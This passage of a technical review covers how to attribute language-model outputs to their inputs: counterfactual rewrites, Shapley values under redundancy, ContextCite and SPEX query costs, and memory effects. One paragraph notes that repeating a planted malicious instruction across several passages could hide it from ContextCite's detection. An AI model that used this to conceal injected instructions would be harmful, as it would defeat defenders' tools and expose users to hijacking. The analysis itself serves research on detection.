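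For one common classifier, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in people's ratings. For service, the predicted rating rose by 1.42 stars and people's ratings by 0.98. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of estimates well aligned, but the gap for service suggests that the classifier gave service more weight than people did.

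They then used the edited reviews to test explanation methods, including one that adapts SHAP to concepts. Most did worse than a simple matching baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of topics and compares the model's outputs on the two reviews.

Human editing is expensive, so researchers have tried having language models write the changed texts. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) report in *LIBERTy* that this had worked better than matching on CEBaB but worked worse on their own benchmark. LIBERTy contains synthetic job applications, medical self-reports and interviews with nurses, each more than 300 words long on average. An explicit causal model sets the facts about each person, and GPT-4o then writes the text. To change one fact, the researchers alter it in the causal model, update everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again from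 the same template.

One of the measures is how often a method correctly orders the effects of two changes. Rewriting scored 0.49, about what guessing would give, and the best matching method scored 0.74. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which CEBaB treats as correct, but not at following the process that generated LIBERTy's texts. Matching also has an advantage in LIBERTy because the matched texts come from that process, while a rewriting model has to guess its rules. The reversal is therefore stronger evidence that the ranking depends on which changed text counts as correct than that rewriting is worse in general. Rewriting worked best when the model was told to hold confounders fixed and let mediators change, as in the question about the raise.

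LIBERTy's results for gender also show why it matters whether we change a value in the row or in the world. In its job applications, gender affects the hiring label only through such things as education and work experience, so changing gender in the causal model changes those too. GPT-4o's predictions moved by 0.208 on the benchmark's scale, compared with a true effect of 0.369 in the simulated data. Toker and colleagues think that training to reduce bias may explain GPT-4o's low sensitivity to demographic facts, but the model might simply weigh education and experience differently from the simulation. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to change the applicant's gender while keeping her qualifications the same.

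Rewriting can introduce unintended changes. A model told to make a reply more polite may also make it longer. If a reward model, which scores replies while another model is being trained, then gives a higher score, it may be responding to the length. *RATE* (2024) handles this by using two imperfect rewrites for each estimate. If both texts in a comparison have been through the rewriting model, the unintended changes it tends to make appear in both and may largely cancel. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead checks the rewrites. Two language models, one of which also wrote the rewrites, grade each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it made the intended change and preserved the rest.

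### Two passages that each suffice

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and two of the retrieved passages, A and B, each give the date. The model doesn't know it otherwise. Removing either passage changes nothing, while removing both makes the answer fail. Let $v$ be the probability of the correct answer, 1 if at least one of the passages is present and 0 if neither is. SHAP's score for A is

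$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(A,B) - v(B)\bigr] = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12 ,$$

and B gets the same. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same calculation, with two identical models in place of the passages, to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy. A half is a fair division of the credit, but SHAP gives the same two halves in quite different situations:

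| How the answer depends on A and B | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Interaction | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | ½, ½ |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | ½, ½ |
| Each adds half | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½, ½ |

The interaction is $v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave out. Someone checking sources would want to know which row applies, because a mistake in one passage could be fatal in the second case but harmless in the first. The three deletions show which row applies, but the SHAP scores don't, because SHAP averages over combinations of passages. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't explain this loss, since its proof changes the model at values away from the input, and a passage is only present or absent.

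Real documents commonly repeat the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in two benchmarks of questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one, 19.5% of the test questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as its source. Often a sentence repeated a number from a chart. An LLM did the labelling. Two human reviewers checked 15 questions that it had labelled as having no copies and found copies for 2 of them, so the true share is probably higher.

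They then took questions each model had answered correctly from six pages and masked either the marked location or every known copy of the fact.

| Model | Questions | Still correct, marked location masked | Still correct, all known copies masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

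For 41% to 56% of the questions, masking one location would have wrongly suggested that the answer did not depend on the fact. The samples are small, but the gap is large for every model. GPT-6.1 Sol was still right about half the time with every known copy masked. It may have already known those facts, worked them out from other numbers on the pages or used copies that the labelling missed. For questions like these, the fact is a better unit to mask than the chart or paragraph, provided someone can find the copies. Yuan and colleagues tried masking copies that a program had found and verified on three models, and this closed 78% of the gap between the two columns.

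Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that redundancy would also be a problem for ContextCite. If five passages each suffice for the answer, the answer fails only when a shortened text omits all five, which happens on average once in 32 random deletions. About 36% of the time, none of 32 shortened versions would omit all five, and every passage would get a score of zero. They advise checking the linear model on a few extra deletions, but those probably wouldn't omit all five either. A single query with all five passages removed would reveal the failure.

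When someone had planted a malicious instruction in the supplied text, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. An attacker could make the instruction much harder for ContextCite to find by repeating it in five passages.

### Counting queries for twenty passages

With 20 passages, deleting each one in turn takes 20 queries and identifies every passage that is individually necessary for the answer. Finding two passages that can each support the answer alone may require deleting each of the 190 possible pairs. If three passages can each do so, deleting pairs will miss them too, because one always remains. Trying every subset takes $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ queries, and an exact SHAP calculation needs all of them. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore treats exact Shapley values as feasible only for small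 numbers of documents. It adds that Shapley values assume the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when all of them were retrieved for the same question.

Choosing each deletion based on earlier results can save most of this work. For the bridge, the user can remove the 20 passages one at a time, putting a passage back only if the model no longer answers correctly without it. After 20 queries only one passage is left, say B. She restores the others, removes B and finds that the answer is still correct, so there must be a second source. She goes through the other 19 in the same way and finds A. In a last query, she removes only A and B and the model no longer gives the correct answer, so every set of passages that gives the answer must include at least one of them. This takes 41 queries instead of 190.

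The procedure assumes that adding a passage never spoils a correct answer, which isn't always true. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that models answered better on average when given only the most influential sentences.

Other methods look for influential groups without testing them all. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, the kind of scheme that recovers a message from a noisy signal, to choose which parts to hide, so that an influential group leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs. For 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 queries to find groups of up to five. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many for equally accurate predictions. It hides random subsets, fits boosted trees to the model's outputs and reads the groups off the trees. Its experiments used between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ queries for $n$ features, which would be 173 to 691 queries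 for 20 passages.

These savings depend on assumptions about the model. SPEX assumes that a few groups account for most of the output, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail otherwise. ProxySPEX also assumes that influential groups contain smaller influential groups. On two tasks, more than 80% of the subgroups checked were influential. Heavy redundancy satisfies the second assumption but not the first. If any one of ten passages is enough to produce the output, the mathematical form used by both methods needs 1,024 terms to describe the result, all but one equally small.

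*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) instead reduces the number of queries needed to estimate the effects of single deletions. It proves that on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ queries are enough to estimate the effects of deleting each token separately, all to within an error $\varepsilon$, however many tokens there are. This takes far fewer queries for long texts, but it doesn't help with the bridge question, where deleting A or B alone has no effect.

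### Sampled answers and hidden probabilities

All these counts assume that one query gives a precise result. ContextCite gets one by computing the probability of the original response under each shortened text. Many commercial services don't allow this. Even a service that reveals the probabilities of the words it generates may not score a response chosen by the user, who then has to sample answers and count them.

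If removing a passage lowers the chance of a particular answer from 90% to 80%, detecting the drop by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection) takes about 200 answers with the passage and 200 without it. Testing 20 passages separately would take about 4,200 answers instead of 21 evaluations, and testing all the pairs would take 38,000 more. Large effects need far fewer answers, and a handful would be enough to detect a drop from 90% to 10%.

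Setting the model to always return its most probable answer removes most of the randomness, but it also hides some effects of changing the input. If removing a passage lowers an answer's probability from 90% to 60%, the model still returns that answer.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven frontier models in this way. Each model answered 1,708 questions once with a correct suggestion from the user, once with a wrong one and four times with no suggestion, which makes 10,248 answers per model. Four answers without a suggestion can still be too few, because an answer that a model would give 30% of the time anyway is missing from all four about 24% of the time. A tester could then wrongly conclude that the suggestion caused that answer.

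Longer answers are also harder to compare, because two samples rarely match word for word and someone has to decide whether they mean the same thing. Simple rules for deciding this make mistakes. Abbas and colleagues searched each answer for the original value, and in one case found "1982" inside "1982-83".

### What the output depends on and how the model computed it

A query shows that the output depends on a piece of text under a particular change, but not how the model used that text. One program might answer the question about the bridge from passage A when it is there and from B otherwise, while another reads both passages and averages the dates. The two programs give the same answers with both passages, with either one and with neither, so deleting passages can't tell them apart. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about their masking tests, which can establish that an answer depends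 on a fact but not which copy of it the model read.

Giving the passages different dates would separate the two programs. If A has 1930 and B has 1932, the first program returns 1930 and the second 1931. But this change also makes the passages contradict each other. A language model may treat contradictory passages differently from ones that agree, as the objections from Qwen2.5-14B show, so the user has to assume that it treats both the same way.

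Memory causes a similar problem. If a model already knows the answer, deleting a passage it used may change nothing. Abbas and colleagues tested how well deletion scores could identify whether an answer came from memory or from the passages, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing the probability of the disputed date with and without all the passages averaged 0.79, which they still consider too inaccurate to act on, because it measures "what the model knew rather than what it *used*".

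Butler and colleagues see finding the inputs that matter as preparation for studying how the model computes with them. A result from Kang and colleagues shows how finding these inputs can suggest ideas about the computation. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the combination of "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley" pushed it towards the error. They suggest that the model may be reacting to the original puzzle. That is plausible, but the queries show only that the wording matters. A further test would be to tell the same story about a tram and a switch. If the errors disappeared, familiar wording would be a more likely cause, but researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether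 it was retrieving the old puzzle.

Much of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, including those used to test ContextCite, SPEX and LIBERTy. The effect of redundant copies is better established for current models, because Yuan and colleagues found it in GPT-6.1 Sol as well as in smaller models. The rates at which older models answer from memory are less likely to hold for current ones, since the rates varied with model size and family even among the six models that Abbas and colleagues tested.
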